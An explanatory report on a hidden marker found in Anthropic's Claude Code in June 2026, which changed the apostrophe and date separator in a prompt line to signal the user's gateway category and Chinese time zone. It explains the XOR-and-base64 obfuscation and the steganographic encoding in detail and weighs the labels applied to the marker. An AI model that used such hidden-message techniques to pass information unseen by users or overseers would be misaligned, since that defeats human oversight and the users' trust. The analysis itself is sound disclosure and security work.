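# The hidden marker in Claude Code: what it did, why Anthropic built it and how it came to be removed

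## Claude Code and the discovery of 30 June 2026

Claude Code is a coding agent made by Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude AI models. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the program reads the project, edits files and runs commands until the task is done. On 30 June 2026 two developers, who go by the names LegitMichel777 and Thereallo, reported that Claude Code contained a feature Anthropic had never mentioned. If a user had set the program to send its traffic somewhere other than Anthropic's address, the feature could change the punctuation of one sentence in the text sent with each request. Anyone who knew the code could tell from the punctuation whether the traffic was going through a listed server and whether the computer was set to a Chinese time zone. Within about a day Anthropic confirmed the feature, called it an experiment and announced its removal.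 The feature never had a public name, so this report uses the neutral term "the marker".

The program on the user's machine is a client, and the model runs on Anthropic's servers. Antiy, a Chinese security company that did its own analysis of the marker, describes how the two work together in *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*. The user submits a task, and the client gathers files and terminal output and assembles them into text for the model. The model returns either an answer or an instruction to use a tool, such as running a command. The client checks that the user permits this, runs the command, and sends the result back to the model. This repeats until the work is finished.

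According to 机器之心's *实锤了：Claude Code偷查用户，时区、中国AI实验室全是关键词* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news site, Claude Code can read files without asking but needs the user's consent to run commands or make edits. But Anthropic has written about "approval fatigue", meaning that most users get into the habit of clicking yes, and its engineers have published cases of agents deleting remote branches of a code repository by mistake, uploading an access token, and trying to run a migration on a live database. Many developers also give such tools access to the file system, the command line and the browser all at once. Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, called this "ridiculous access" but added that it is the whole point of such tools, since they need the context to be useful.

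Along with the user's own words, the client sends the model a system prompt, background text that the user normally does not see and that holds instructions and facts the model would otherwise lack. One of those facts is the date, because a model has no clock. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives the current date as its example of what the prompt is for in the Claude website and phone apps. In Claude Code, the date was on its own line, which carried the marker: "Today's date is 2026-06-30." In the code that Thereallo published, the client also adds the user's email address in the same part of the prompt, in a plain English sentence.

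A suspicious user had no official text to compare that line with, because Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its consumer apps but not that of Claude Code. The programmer Willison (2026) expressed regret about this in September in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*. Outsiders keep an archive of the Claude Code prompts from each release.

### Why anyone changes the address

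By default, Claude Code sends its requests to api.anthropic.com. If the ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL setting contains a different address, called a custom base URL, the requests go there instead, including the system prompt. That address usually belongs to a gateway, a server that passes each request on to a model provider and returns the answer.

Companies have good, ordinary reasons to want a gateway. A firm with several hundred programmers would like to see who is spending what and be able to stop it. For autumn 2026, the public Claude Code changelog (Anthropic, 2026) lists monthly budgets shared by a group, cost reports per developer and per day, rules about which staff may reach which provider, and logs of which content filter was triggered. Those entries came after the events of June, but Anthropic was already accommodating gateways before then. On 27 March 2026, six days before releasing the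 first version with the marker, it added a session identifier to each request so that proxies (servers that relay traffic) could group requests without reading their contents. So Anthropic was helping people put servers between themselves and its models at about the time it began to classify those servers.

Thereallo's list of other users includes research setups, local proxies and model routers. A local proxy runs on the developer's own computer and can record everything the client sends. A router distributes requests among several models, so someone can keep Claude Code's interface while another company's model does some of the work. Schmalbach (2026), in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, adds less respectable ones: pools of shared accounts, resold subscriptions, and services that sell access in places where Anthropic does not.

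China is the main such place. According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026), Anthropic withholds its models there for national security reasons, and Chinese developers get access with foreign phone numbers and credit cards. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* reports that engineers at several Chinese technology companies said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. A reseller can serve them by holding Claude accounts abroad, running a gateway, and giving each customer an address to put in the base URL setting. Claude Code then works more or less as usual for the customer, but Anthropic receives the requests from the reseller's server and cannot see the customer's computer.

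A bank's IT department and a shop that sells other people's accounts can both use this setting, so using it proves nothing about the user.

### The discovery

LegitMichel777 found the code while trying to restore a feature that Anthropic had disabled. This took reverse engineering, which means working out a program's source code from the finished product. Claude Code ships as minified JavaScript, in which a tool has compressed the source and shortened the readable names to a few letters. LegitMichel777 posted the findings on Reddit on 30 June. According to *Anthropic回应Claude Code暗藏代码检测中国用户* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the post was based on version 2.1.196 and traced the code back to version 2.1.91, released on 2 April.

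Thereallo, who had been inspecting the program for privacy reasons, published an analysis of version 2.1.196 the same day. Thereallo believed that software able to read a repository and run commands "should be boring". The copy carried Anthropic's digital signature and a time stamp of 29 June, so it was a day old and was Anthropic's own work, and nobody had tampered with it after Anthropic signed it.

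IT之家 lists six function names from the Reddit post (Crt, Rrt, e0t, Zup, edp and Vla), and all six appear in Thereallo's listing. Such names are generated when code is minified and change between builds, so the match is good evidence that both developers were reading the same code. It doesn't show whether they found the marker independently. Thereallo does not mention the Reddit post, and several outlets say Reddit came first, but the order of events that day is not firmly established.

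The evidence for both discoveries was the code itself, so neither required observing the marker in operation. Thereallo had no custom base URL, and said that on that machine the program would have produced the ordinary date line. This probably explains how the marker lasted almost three months in a program that many people take apart for fun. A developer in Berlin who recorded the traffic through a local proxy would most likely have seen a normal apostrophe and a normal date, because the proxy's address would match nothing on the list.

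A verification report on the code-sharing site GitHub, covering versions 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196, soon confirmed the claim. Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* names the report's writer as the security researcher Adnane Khan and quotes his verdict that the claim was "verified true in every material particular". Someone also reported the practice as issue 72518 in Anthropic's public repository for Claude Code, calling it "unacceptable without explicit disclosure and user consent".

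Schmalbach's check is the most useful because he looked at old versions as well as new ones. In version 2.1.90, the date line was plain text with the date inserted. Version 2.1.91 replaced it with a call to a function that read the base URL setting before writing the sentence. He found the same structure in 2.1.92 and, under new scrambled names, in the Linux build of 2.1.196 on 30 June. He reproduced the output on his own machine but did not record live traffic, and he noted that what reaches Anthropic depends on the gateway in between.

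### March or April

Anthropic's account of when this began is slightly different. Thariq Shihipar, who works on the Claude Code team, replied on X that it was "an experiment we launched in March" (quoted in The Decoder). Agentpedia's claim that no source has quoted Anthropic on a March experiment is wrong. *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026), published in Ars Technica, also attributes the March date to Shihipar.

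Both dates can be true. Anthropic may have written the code or tried it internally in March and shipped it to the public on 2 April, or Shihipar may have been rounding by a couple of days. Schmalbach's comparison makes it hard to believe that this code was in the public program before 2.1.91. On 31 March Anthropic accidentally published the readable source code of version 2.1.88, in an incident that the security company Trend Micro has described. The date line was still plain in the later version 2.1.90, so people who combed through the leaked source in April would presumably not have found the marker.

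The code reached users' machines in April, ten weeks before the US government's decision of 12 June to suspend foreign nationals' access to certain Anthropic models. The dates therefore rule out the suggestion in *Claude Code's hidden tracker was an "experiment," says Anthropic* (2026), from the security company Malwarebytes, that the marker may have been a response to that decision.

| Date (2026) | Event |
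|---|---|
| March | Anthropic launches the experiment, by Shihipar's account |
| 27 March | Anthropic adds a session identifier to requests for the benefit of proxies |
| 31 March | The source code of version 2.1.88 leaks |
| 2 April | Version 2.1.91 comes out, the first in which Schmalbach and LegitMichel777 found the marker |
| 29 June | Time stamp on the copy of version 2.1.196 that Thereallo examined |
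| 30 June | LegitMichel777 posts on Reddit; Thereallo publishes the analysis; Schmalbach checks the current release |
| 1 July | News sites carry the GitHub verification report and Shihipar's reply; version 2.1.197 comes out, by Agentpedia's account in the early hours |
| 3 July | Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, bans Claude Code at work, as Belanger reports |
| 7 July | Malwarebytes notes that Anthropic has published no detailed account of the feature |

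Sources differ slightly on these dates, mostly because of time zones. IT之家, for example, expected the corrected version on 2 July, while American and European accounts give 1 July.

### Who found it, and who said what

News outlets disagreed on whom to credit for the discovery. The Decoder names LegitMichel777 as the first to expose the feature, while Belanger and Malwarebytes name only Thereallo. Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) credits "a cybersecurity newsletter", probably International Cyber Digest. ChinaTechNews.com's *Did Anthropic secretly monitor Chinese Claude Code users?* (2026) cites International Cyber Digest for the story but says it originated on Reddit. 机器之心 treats the Reddit poster and the writer of the GitHub report as one person, but Agentpedia names the writer of the GitHub report and looks more reliable on this point.

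The confusion between the two discoverers' names matters because they judged the marker very differently. LegitMichel777 called it spyware and, as quoted by The Decoder, "a fundamental violation of user trust", and warned that a program with full access to files and the command line could later be used for remote control or data theft. Thereallo called it "not a malicious feature" and thought it made sense to want to detect resellers, but objected to the hiding. In *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别"中国AI"的隐藏代码*, written for the Chinese developer site CSDN, 屠 (2026) attributed LegitMichel777's spyware charge and warning about remote control to Thereallo.

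Something similar seems to have happened at Ars Technica. Belanger's article opens with a security researcher who condemned the tracking as a "serious breach of user trust", and the next paragraph identifies the researcher as Thereallo. That phrase is not in Thereallo's post, where the closest remark is the milder one that hiding the signal "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe". The phrase is much closer to LegitMichel777's "fundamental violation of user trust", and the two were most likely mixed up, though Thereallo may also have used the words somewhere else. Unless the original is found, the quotation is not reliable evidence of what Thereallo thought.

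The word "scary" in a headline on the financial news site ZeroHedge appears to come from a sentence by Thereallo: "Coding agents already live on the wrong side of a scary boundary." The sentence is about all coding agents. Thereallo goes on to list what they can do, from summarising secrets by accident to pushing changes to a repository, and says that most developers accept the risk because the gain in productivity is worth it. On this account, coding agents had crossed the boundary before Anthropic changed the apostrophe. Belanger quotes the sentence correctly, but under a subheading in which Anthropic's tracking crossed the "scary boundary", which makes it easy to go on to call the tracker itself scary. ZeroHedge's editors could also have chosen such a common word on their own.

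## How the marker hid information in a date

The marker's code, in the tidied version that Thereallo published, consists of seven small functions. It reads the custom base URL and the time zone name from the user's machine, derives three yes-or-no answers from them, and encodes those answers in the punctuation of the sentence "Today's date is 2026-06-30."

Schmalbach looked for other inputs and found none. The code does not look up the computer's public IP address, inspect its network connections or check for a VPN, a service that makes traffic appear to come from somewhere else. Switching on a VPN therefore does not change the marker. In *Anthropic偷偷在Claude Code中植入了隐形代码*, republished by the Chinese business site Huxiu, the blogger 数字生命卡兹克 (2026) pointed out that the time zone is a good clue in that case because Chinese developers who send their traffic abroad still live by Beijing time and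 keep their computers set to it.

### From the base URL to the sentence

The code first checks ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL. If it is empty or points to api.anthropic.com, the client writes the ordinary sentence and skips the remaining checks, including the one that reads the time zone. A developer in Shanghai who connected directly to Anthropic therefore got the same sentence as a developer in Ohio.

For any other address, the code extracts the hostname, the part that names the server, and converts it to lower case. For example, it reduces llm.example.com/v1 to llm.example.com. If the setting is not a valid address, there is no hostname to check, so both list tests return "no", but the time-zone test still applies.

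The time-zone test looks for two of the standard names that computers use to identify time zones. Asia/Shanghai is Beijing time, and Asia/Urumqi is the local time of Xinjiang in the far west, two hours behind. Hong Kong, Taipei and Singapore keep the same time as Shanghai, but they have their own time-zone names, so they do not match.

A hostname matches the list of domains if it is identical to an entry or ends with a dot followed by an entry. Since baidu.com is on the list, both baidu.com and api.baidu.com match, but notbaidu.com does not because it has no dot before "baidu.com". The shortest entry, "cn", matches every hostname that ends in .cn, China's national domain.

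The second list contains keywords and uses a looser rule, under which a keyword matches if it appears anywhere in the hostname. For example, "deepseek" matches api.deepseek.com and would also match a hobbyist's my-deepseek-test.example.com.

Thereallo's listing labels the three answers "known", "labKw" and "cnTZ". Minifying tools usually keep such labels while shortening the names around them, so these are probably Anthropic's own terms for a known domain, a laboratory keyword and a Chinese time zone. The same function also returns the hostname, but the function that writes the sentence does not use it. The finished line therefore showed a gateway's category but not its address.

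The last step is to write the date. The two list answers together determine the apostrophe in "Today's", and the time-zone answer determines the character between the parts of the date. The characters come from Unicode, the standard that assigns each character a number, called a code point. The table takes its code points from Thereallo's listing and its Unicode names from Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* (2026), a security vendor's analysis. The byte values, which can be used to search a recorded request, come from Agentpedia.

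| Result of the check | Character | Unicode name | Code point | Bytes sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither list matches | ' | Apostrophe | U+0027 | 27 |
| Only the domain list matches | ’ | Right single quotation mark | U+2019 | e2 80 99 |
| Only a keyword matches | ʼ | Modifier letter apostrophe | U+02BC | ca bc |
| Both match | ʹ | Modifier letter prime | U+02B9 | ca b9 |
| Any other time zone | - | Hyphen-minus | U+002D | 2d |
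| Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi | / | Solidus (slash) | U+002F | 2f |

The ordinary sentence is 27 bytes long. Using U+2019 makes it 29 bytes, and using either of the other two characters makes it 28. The slash doesn't change the length.

The Decoder wrote that users cannot see the difference, and 数字生命卡兹克 likewise described both changes as almost invisible. This is fair for the apostrophe, since the four characters look nearly the same in the fonts that programmers use. The slash is easy to see, but it went unnoticed because nobody expects a date format to contain a message. Chinese computers also commonly show the date as year, month and day with slashes between them, so a user in Shanghai who spotted the change would probably have blamed the regional settings.

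U+2019 also had an innocent explanation, because word processors insert that curly apostrophe automatically. The other two characters are much harder to explain away. Their main users are linguists, who need them to write down sounds and transliterate foreign alphabets, and neither character belongs in an English sentence about the date.

Screenshots are therefore poor evidence for or against the marker. Penligent adds that copied text can also mislead, because some editors and logging systems change curly quotation marks to straight ones or the reverse. To check, a developer had to record the request as it left the machine and inspect its bytes.

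### Eight combinations, three bits

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The date line can use any of four apostrophes and either of two separators, which gives 4 × 2 = 8 combinations. Since 8 = 2³, one date line can carry at most three bits, one for each question in the code. 数字生命卡兹克 put the figure at two to three bits and Agentpedia at roughly three.

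One of the eight combinations, however, a straight apostrophe with hyphens, is the ordinary sentence. The client writes it when all three answers are "no", and also when there is no custom base URL and the code has checked nothing. Someone who saw only the date line could not tell whether a programmer in Munich was behind an unlisted company gateway. The other seven combinations all show that the user had set a custom base URL.

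The marker could carry at most three bits per request, but the average was presumably far lower because most people never change the base URL. Suppose that 99 requests in 100 contained the ordinary sentence and the other was equally likely to contain any of the seven alternatives. The average would then be −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ (0.01 ÷ 7), or about 0.11 bits per request. These percentages are invented, since Anthropic has published no figures, but any realistic split gives a small number.

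Sending more requests would not have revealed anything more either, because the same computer with the same settings produces the same combination each time. Eight groups are also far too few to single out one person among all Claude Code users, and Penligent found no sign that the marker uniquely identified a device. Penligent also cautions that nobody outside Anthropic knows whether its servers used all eight combinations, since the code shows only what the client could produce.

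### Six cases worked through

The cases below apply the rules to particular settings. The names ending in example.com and example.cn stand in for a company's own gateway.

| Custom base URL | Time zone | On the domain list? | Keyword? | Apostrophe | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Asia/Shanghai | Not checked | Not checked | U+0027 | 2026-06-30 |
| llm.example.com | Europe/Berlin | No | No | U+0027 | 2026-06-30 |
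| llm.example.com | Asia/Shanghai | No | No | U+0027 | 2026/06/30 |
| llm.example.cn | Asia/Shanghai | Yes, through "cn" | No | U+2019 | 2026/06/30 |
| api.deepseek.com | Europe/Berlin | No | Yes, "deepseek" | U+02BC | 2026-06-30 |
| api.moonshot.ai | Asia/Shanghai | Yes, through "moonshot.ai" | Yes, "moonshot" | U+02B9 | 2026/06/30 |

The DeepSeek result comes from Schmalbach's reproduction of the code. He also tried proxyai.com from Berlin, which gave U+2019 with hyphens, and deepseek.cn from Shanghai, which gave U+02B9 with slashes. The other rows follow from Thereallo's listing.

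The first and third rows describe people in the same city, but only the third gets a slash. They differ in the gateway, so the time zone alone never changed anything. A German manufacturer with one gateway for all its offices would have sent dates with hyphens from Berlin and with slashes from Shanghai.

The addresses in the last two rows belong to DeepSeek and Moonshot, both Chinese AI companies, yet they get different apostrophes. This is because moonshot.ai is on the domain list and deepseek.com evidently is not, or Schmalbach's test would have given U+02B9. DeepSeek's address matches only the keyword. So the difference between U+02BC and U+02B9 did not reliably correspond to any difference between the gateways, and sometimes reflected only which names somebody at Anthropic had entered in which list.

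The address dashscope.aliyuncs.com, where Alibaba offers its Qwen models, would have matched on both counts, because aliyuncs.com is on the domain list and "dashscope" is a keyword. Someone who pointed Claude Code there to use Qwen would have sent U+02B9 to Alibaba, and there was no reason for the request to go on to Anthropic.

### What was on the lists

The keyword list has 11 entries, all connected with Chinese AI. Seven are based on company names: deepseek, moonshot, minimax, zhipu, baichuan, stepfun and 01ai (for 01.AI). The other four are less obvious. "Bigmodel" is Zhipu's platform for developers, "dashscope" is Alibaba's service for renting models, and "volces" comes from the address of ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. "Xaminim" is "minimax" spelt backwards.

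The domain list is much longer. 数字生命卡兹克 decoded it on his own computer, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex to reverse-engineer Claude Code, and counted 147 domains. Schmalbach got the same count, and so did the verification report on GitHub, according to 机器之心. Antiy found the same time zones, hostname check and keywords.

The entries that Thereallo and Schmalbach published fall roughly into these groups:

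| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| A whole national domain | cn |
| Large Chinese internet companies | baidu.com, jd.com, netease.com, 163.com, kuaishou.com, xiaohongshu.com, sankuai.com (the delivery company Meituan) |
| Names that look like internal company networks | alibaba-inc.com, antgroup-inc.cn, bytedance.net, bilibili.co |
| Cloud hosting | aliyuncs.com, jdcloud.com, cn-shanghai.fcapp.run |
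| AI companies | moonshot.ai, stepfun-inc.com, iflytek.com |
| Apparent resellers and gateways | anyrouter.top, claude-opus.top, openclaude.me, proxyai.com, yunwu.ai, zenmux.ai |

The most informative entries are the domains that look internal to a company. The published list has bilibili.co and bytedance.net, whereas the public sites of Bilibili, a video service, and ByteDance are at bilibili.com and bytedance.com. 数字生命卡兹克 describes these entries as the internal proxies of big Chinese companies, and says that a large employer cannot practically register a separate Claude account for every programmer, so it sets up one relay that all of them use. Whoever compiled the list seems to have been looking for such relays as well as for shops that sell access to strangers.

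The entries differ enormously in how much they cover. "cn" covers millions of websites, most of them unrelated to AI. aliyuncs.com covers servers that many unrelated customers rent from Alibaba's cloud, while yunwu.zeabur.app matches only one site on a hosting service called Zeabur. So the number 147 gives very little idea of how many gateways the list could match.

The entry antgroup-inc.cn is also redundant, because "cn" already covers it. Anthropic may have collected specific addresses first and added the broad entry later, or merged lists from several places without removing the overlap.

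### How "cn" became "ODU="

The time-zone names are in plain text in Thereallo's listing, but Anthropic had encoded the two lists with two simple transformations, which the program reversed whenever it needed to read the lists.

The first is XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. A computer stores each letter as a number, and the code combines every one of those numbers with 91. For the entry "cn" it works like this:

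| Letter | Number | In binary | 91 in binary | Result in binary | Result | As a character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 99 | 01100011 | 01011011 | 00111000 | 56 | 8 |
| n | 110 | 01101110 | 01011011 | 00110101 | 53 | 5 |

So "cn" turns into "85". That result is readable, but XOR often produces control characters and other bytes that are awkward to keep in source code. Base64 avoids this by rewriting any sequence of bytes using only letters, digits and a few signs. It splits the data into groups of six bits and looks each group up in a fixed table of 64 characters. The two bytes of "85" make 16 bits. With two zeros added to the end, they become 001110, 000011 and 010100, or 14, 3 and 20, which the table converts to O, D and U. An equals sign fills the last place, giving "ODU=".

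That exact string doesn't appear in the real program, because Anthropic stored each list as a single piece of text, with commas between the entries, and encoded the whole text at once. The domain list begins with "cn" and a comma, which become "ODV3", and the rest of the encoded text follows without a visible break. To use the list, the program decodes the base64, applies XOR with 91 again, and splits the text at the commas.

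This defeats the easiest kind of inspection, in which people extract all the readable text from a program and search it for interesting words. A search for "baidu" or "deepseek" would not have turned up these lists. The Decoder, summarising LegitMichel777, reports that the XOR step kept the material out of a simple text dump. A search for "Asia/Shanghai" could still have led to the right function, if someone had thought to try it.

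The scheme offered no protection against anyone who had found the function. Encryption depends on keeping a key from the reader, and here the key is in the same program as the text, so The Decoder's term "XOR encryption" does not fit. Applying XOR again with the same number also restores the original value. For example, 99 combined with 91 gives 56, and 56 combined with 91 gives 99. Even without the key, a reader would have only 256 possible values to try, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. The simplest approach is to copy the decoding function, which is a few lines long, and run it.

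Anthropic could have made the domain list harder to read by storing a hash of each name, a value that is easy to compute from the name but hard to turn back into it. Programs often use hashes to recognise an entry without revealing it. A determined reader could still have tested likely names one at a time, but could not have printed the whole list. Either Anthropic only meant to discourage casual readers or it did not think the list deserved more effort.

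### Where the sentence travelled

Thereallo and most news reports place the date line in the system prompt, which is right if the term is used loosely. But a request to the model has a separate field named "system", and the date line was probably outside it.

Just before the marker appeared, the developer coolbeevip recorded in *抓包逆向分析智能体运行时* what version 2.1.89 of Claude Code sent while working on a real project. The "system" field held the general instructions. The date was in the first message of the conversation, before the user's own words, in a block labelled as a system reminder. Below the date was a note that this context "may or may not be relevant" and that the model should normally not respond to it.

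Tangled's *source dump of claude code*, a copy of the source code that leaked in March, matches this. In it, the date is part of what the code calls the user context, which the client adds at the start of a conversation and then keeps. Schmalbach found that version 2.1.91 changed how the client composed the date entry but reported no change to where it went. Unless Anthropic moved the entry at the same time, the altered sentence was in the same reminder block.

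Because a model keeps no record of earlier requests, the client resends the conversation each time, including the date line. When coolbeevip entered a single prompt asking for a list of possible improvements to the project, Claude Code first sent a short request for a session title, without the date. It then included the date in the main request, the request to a helper agent that explored the files, and the main agent's request for a summary. With a matching gateway and a later version of Claude Code, all the requests containing the date would also have contained the marker.

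The recorded requests also contained a "metadata" field with a long device identifier and a session identifier, and a line at the top of the "system" field that gave the version of Claude Code. These entries have names, so an administrator who reads the request can see what they are for and remove them if company policy requires it. According to 机器之心's account of the GitHub report, the results of the gateway and time-zone checks had no such field and appeared only in the date sentence.

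By version 2.1.196, the client also included a sentence with the user's email address next to the date whenever it knew the address. The leaked March source has no such sentence there, so Anthropic must have added it between the two versions. Unlike the three bits in the date line, an email address can identify a person, and any gateway that received the request could read it.

The marker code did not change the apostrophe in the email sentence, in the words "The user's email address is". On a machine with a matching gateway, the date and email sentences would have had different apostrophes within a few lines of each other. A developer who recorded the request and compared the bytes could have found the marker without reverse-engineering the program.

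## Tracker, telemetry, spyware or backdoor

Within weeks of the discovery, people were using at least five names for the marker. LegitMichel777 called it spyware, Thereallo called it prompt steganography, Belanger and Malwarebytes called it a tracker, and Schmalbach described it as fingerprinting. A Chinese agency used the word "backdoor", as did a Penligent headline. Penligent's article argued that the word was too strong but defended keeping it because many readers search for it.

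These names make different claims of fact, and the published code is enough to check most of them.

| Property | Does the published code have it? | Names that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the existence of a message | Yes | Steganography |
| Reports on the user's setup | Yes | Telemetry, tracker, spyware |
| Undisclosed | Yes | Spyware, and usually backdoor |
| Singles out one device | No | Device fingerprint |
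| Follows one person's activity | Not by itself | Tracker, in the strict sense |
| Collects files, passwords or keystrokes | No | Spyware, as most people understand it |
| Gives someone access to the computer or control of it | No | Backdoor |

### Steganography and covert channels

The glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, defines *steganography* as communicating "in a way that hides the existence of the communication". The date sentence fits this definition because it gave the model the date while its choice of punctuation carried a second message that nobody reading the sentence would suspect.

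The marker was weak steganography, though, because it had no secret key. Ross Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* makes the usual assumption that the opponent already knows the method, so only a key protects the message. Once Thereallo had published the code, anyone with a recorded request could read the punctuation as well as Anthropic could.

The standard model of hidden communication is the prisoners' problem, from *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984). In Anderson's retelling, Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape. The warden, Willy, reads every letter and will put them in solitary confinement if he sees anything encrypted, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent. Simmons was working on arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would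 report information such as the number of missiles without revealing their location, and each side had to worry about what else the other's equipment might secretly transmit.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives a one-bit example. The host country holds a key that decrypts each message, so it can check that the contents are what both sides agreed. But two encrypted versions decrypt to the same message. The sender uses the first version for a 0 and the second for a 1. The receiver can tell the versions apart and so learns one extra bit, while the host sees only the agreed contents when it decrypts the message.

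The marker used the same trick with four versions of an apostrophe. In this comparison, Claude Code is Alice, Anthropic is Bob, and the user or the company's gateway administrator is the warden. The comparison is imperfect because Willy, the original warden, knows that his prisoners want to escape, while Claude Code's users had no reason to suspect anything. Claude Code's warden also has the program on his own computer and can take it apart, which is how the marker was discovered.

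Anderson also distinguishes passive wardens, who only watch, from active ones, who alter what passes through. American postal censors in the Second World War were active wardens. One changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram and got the reply "is father dead or deceased?" A gateway that routinely straightens curly quotation marks would have been an unintentional active warden, erasing U+2019 but probably leaving the slashes alone.

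"Covert channel" sounds like another word for the same thing, but it has a narrower technical meaning. The term comes from Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, which is about a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to stop the program from leaking that data to its owner. This is very close to the position of a Claude Code user. Lampson sorts the possible leaks into three groups:

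- storage that the program can write to and an outsider can read
- legitimate channels, which exist to carry information to the owner anyway
- covert channels, which nobody meant to carry information at all, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is

Lampson's example of a legitimate channel is the bill. The owner has to receive a copy, so the program can encode something in the amounts. The date sentence is similar because it belonged in the request, and only its punctuation carried the marker. By Lampson's classification, then, the marker abused a legitimate channel and was not a covert one.

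Later usage supports the same conclusion. Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* reserves the term "covert channel" for communication between processes that are not permitted to communicate. When two parties are allowed to communicate and one hides something extra in the permitted content, Millen calls it information hiding. Shirey's *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (2007), a reference work for people who write internet standards, adds that a covert channel violates the system's security policy. The marker could do that at a bank whose policy lists every kind of data that may be sent out, but not on the computer of a freelancer who has no such policy. Penligent's phrase "covert environment-classification channel" is fine as ordinary English, but a specialist would probably say information hiding.

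Lampson's remedy is to let the customer determine what goes into the channel. For Claude Code, that would mean a gateway that replaces the date sentence with its own. He thought that restricting the form of the bill could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", a range that includes the three bits the marker needed, but that eliminating it was much harder.

### Telemetry

None of the standard security glossaries used here settles the meaning of telemetry. Programmers generally use the word for data that a program reports to its maker about its own use or surroundings, and the marker fits that description.

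However, the marker was unlike the telemetry that Anthropic documents. According to Penligent's summary of that documentation, Claude Code reports measurements such as speed, reliability and patterns of use, leaves out code and file paths, and stops if the user turns on a setting called DISABLE_TELEMETRY. Ordinary telemetry also has named fields that an administrator can find and block, whereas the marker was only punctuation.

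Penligent asks whether DISABLE_TELEMETRY also turned off the marker, and finds no answer in the public documentation. The code Thereallo published suggests that it did not. The functions that compose the date sentence read the base URL, the time zone and the two lists, and none of the published code checks the telemetry setting. Thereallo left out a few small helper functions that could contain such a check, though that would be an odd place for it. Most likely, a developer who had turned telemetry off and used a listed gateway still sent the marker.

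"Undisclosed telemetry" is therefore accurate. "Telemetry" alone is too kind, because it suggests something a user could have found in the manual.

### Fingerprint

The RFC Editor's 2013 guide for protocol designers, *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols*, defines a fingerprint as "a set of information elements that identifies a device or application instance". Websites can build one from details such as a browser's fonts, screen size and language. Each detail is common, but the combination may belong to only one computer.

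The marker also combined several details, but too few to single out one user. Picking one user out of N equally likely users takes log₂ N bits, which is about 20 bits for a million users, and the marker had at most three. If a million users were spread evenly over the eight possible combinations, they would form groups of 125,000 people with the same marker. The guide calls such a group an anonymity set.

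Real groups would have varied in size. Almost everyone would have been in the group with the ordinary sentence, and some of the rarer combinations may have had very few users. If only one person in the world had used a gateway with "zhipu" in its name, outside the listed domains, from a computer on Urumqi time, that person's requests would have been distinguishable from everyone else's. But that would have happened by chance, and Anthropic could not have known from the punctuation that the group had only one member.

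Schmalbach's title describes Claude Code as fingerprinting routers, not people. "Fingerprinting" slightly overstates it, and "classification" is a better word, because the marker sent only the router's category. A customer of anyrouter.top and a customer of yunwu.ai in the same time zone produced identical sentences.

### Tracker

"Tracker" is the most popular of the names and the hardest to judge. The strictest definition comes from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web. Its *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019) defines tracking as collecting data about "a particular user's activity across multiple distinct contexts" and keeping, using or sharing it outside the context it came from. A context is anything controlled by one party or by several parties jointly. The typical case is an advertising company that recognises the same reader on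 a newspaper's site and then on a pharmacy's.

The marker does not fit this well, because it reported two settings on the user's machine and nothing about what the user did. On the other hand, a listed gateway usually belongs to another company, so Anthropic could learn from the marker that the user had dealings with a company of that kind. But a single fact about where requests go is much less than a record of somebody's activity across the web.

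Most people use "tracker" more loosely, for anything that quietly reports where they are or what they are using. The marker was a tracker in this sense. Claude Code reported on the user's time zone, which gives a rough location, and on the gateway, which is a service the user has chosen, without disclosing that it did so. Penligent, which is careful about the other labels, accepts "hidden tracker" as a fair description of undisclosed classification. Malwarebytes used the same phrase in its headline.

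The eight combinations could not by themselves follow one person over time, which is what the word "tracker" suggests. If Anthropic received a request with a curly apostrophe and slashes on Monday and another with the same punctuation on Tuesday, they could have come from one laptop or from two different people, because the date sentence contained no name or number to connect them.

### What the account adds

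The date sentence, however, reached Anthropic together with a credential. Every request to a Claude model must include one, such as a subscription login or an API key (a long password for programs), so that Anthropic knows which account to charge. The credential already linked an account's requests from different days, and the marker added a fact about that account.

With the account attached, the marker could work as a crude tracker in the usual sense of the word. For example, a German engineer's employer might run one gateway in Frankfurt, at an address on neither list, that passes on each employee's own credential. While she works in Berlin, the dates in her conversations have hyphens. If she flies to Shanghai and her laptop adjusts its clock, the dates in her next conversation have slashes. All her requests still reach Anthropic from Frankfurt, but someone who compared her conversations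 before and after the flight could tell that she had probably gone to China.

Whether the marker can be linked to an individual user depends on how the gateway handles credentials. Penligent notes that setting a custom base URL doesn't necessarily replace the user's own subscription login. If a company uses one API key for all its staff, the slashes show only that someone there has a computer set to a Chinese time zone. A reseller that routes fifty customers through one Claude account replaces their credentials with its own, so the marker is tied to the reseller's account and doesn't identify individual customers.

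They would stay there only if the gateway also removed the other identifiers. The client sent a device identifier and, in later versions, the user's email address if it had one. A gateway that replaced only the credential would have passed on the three answers along with those identifiers.

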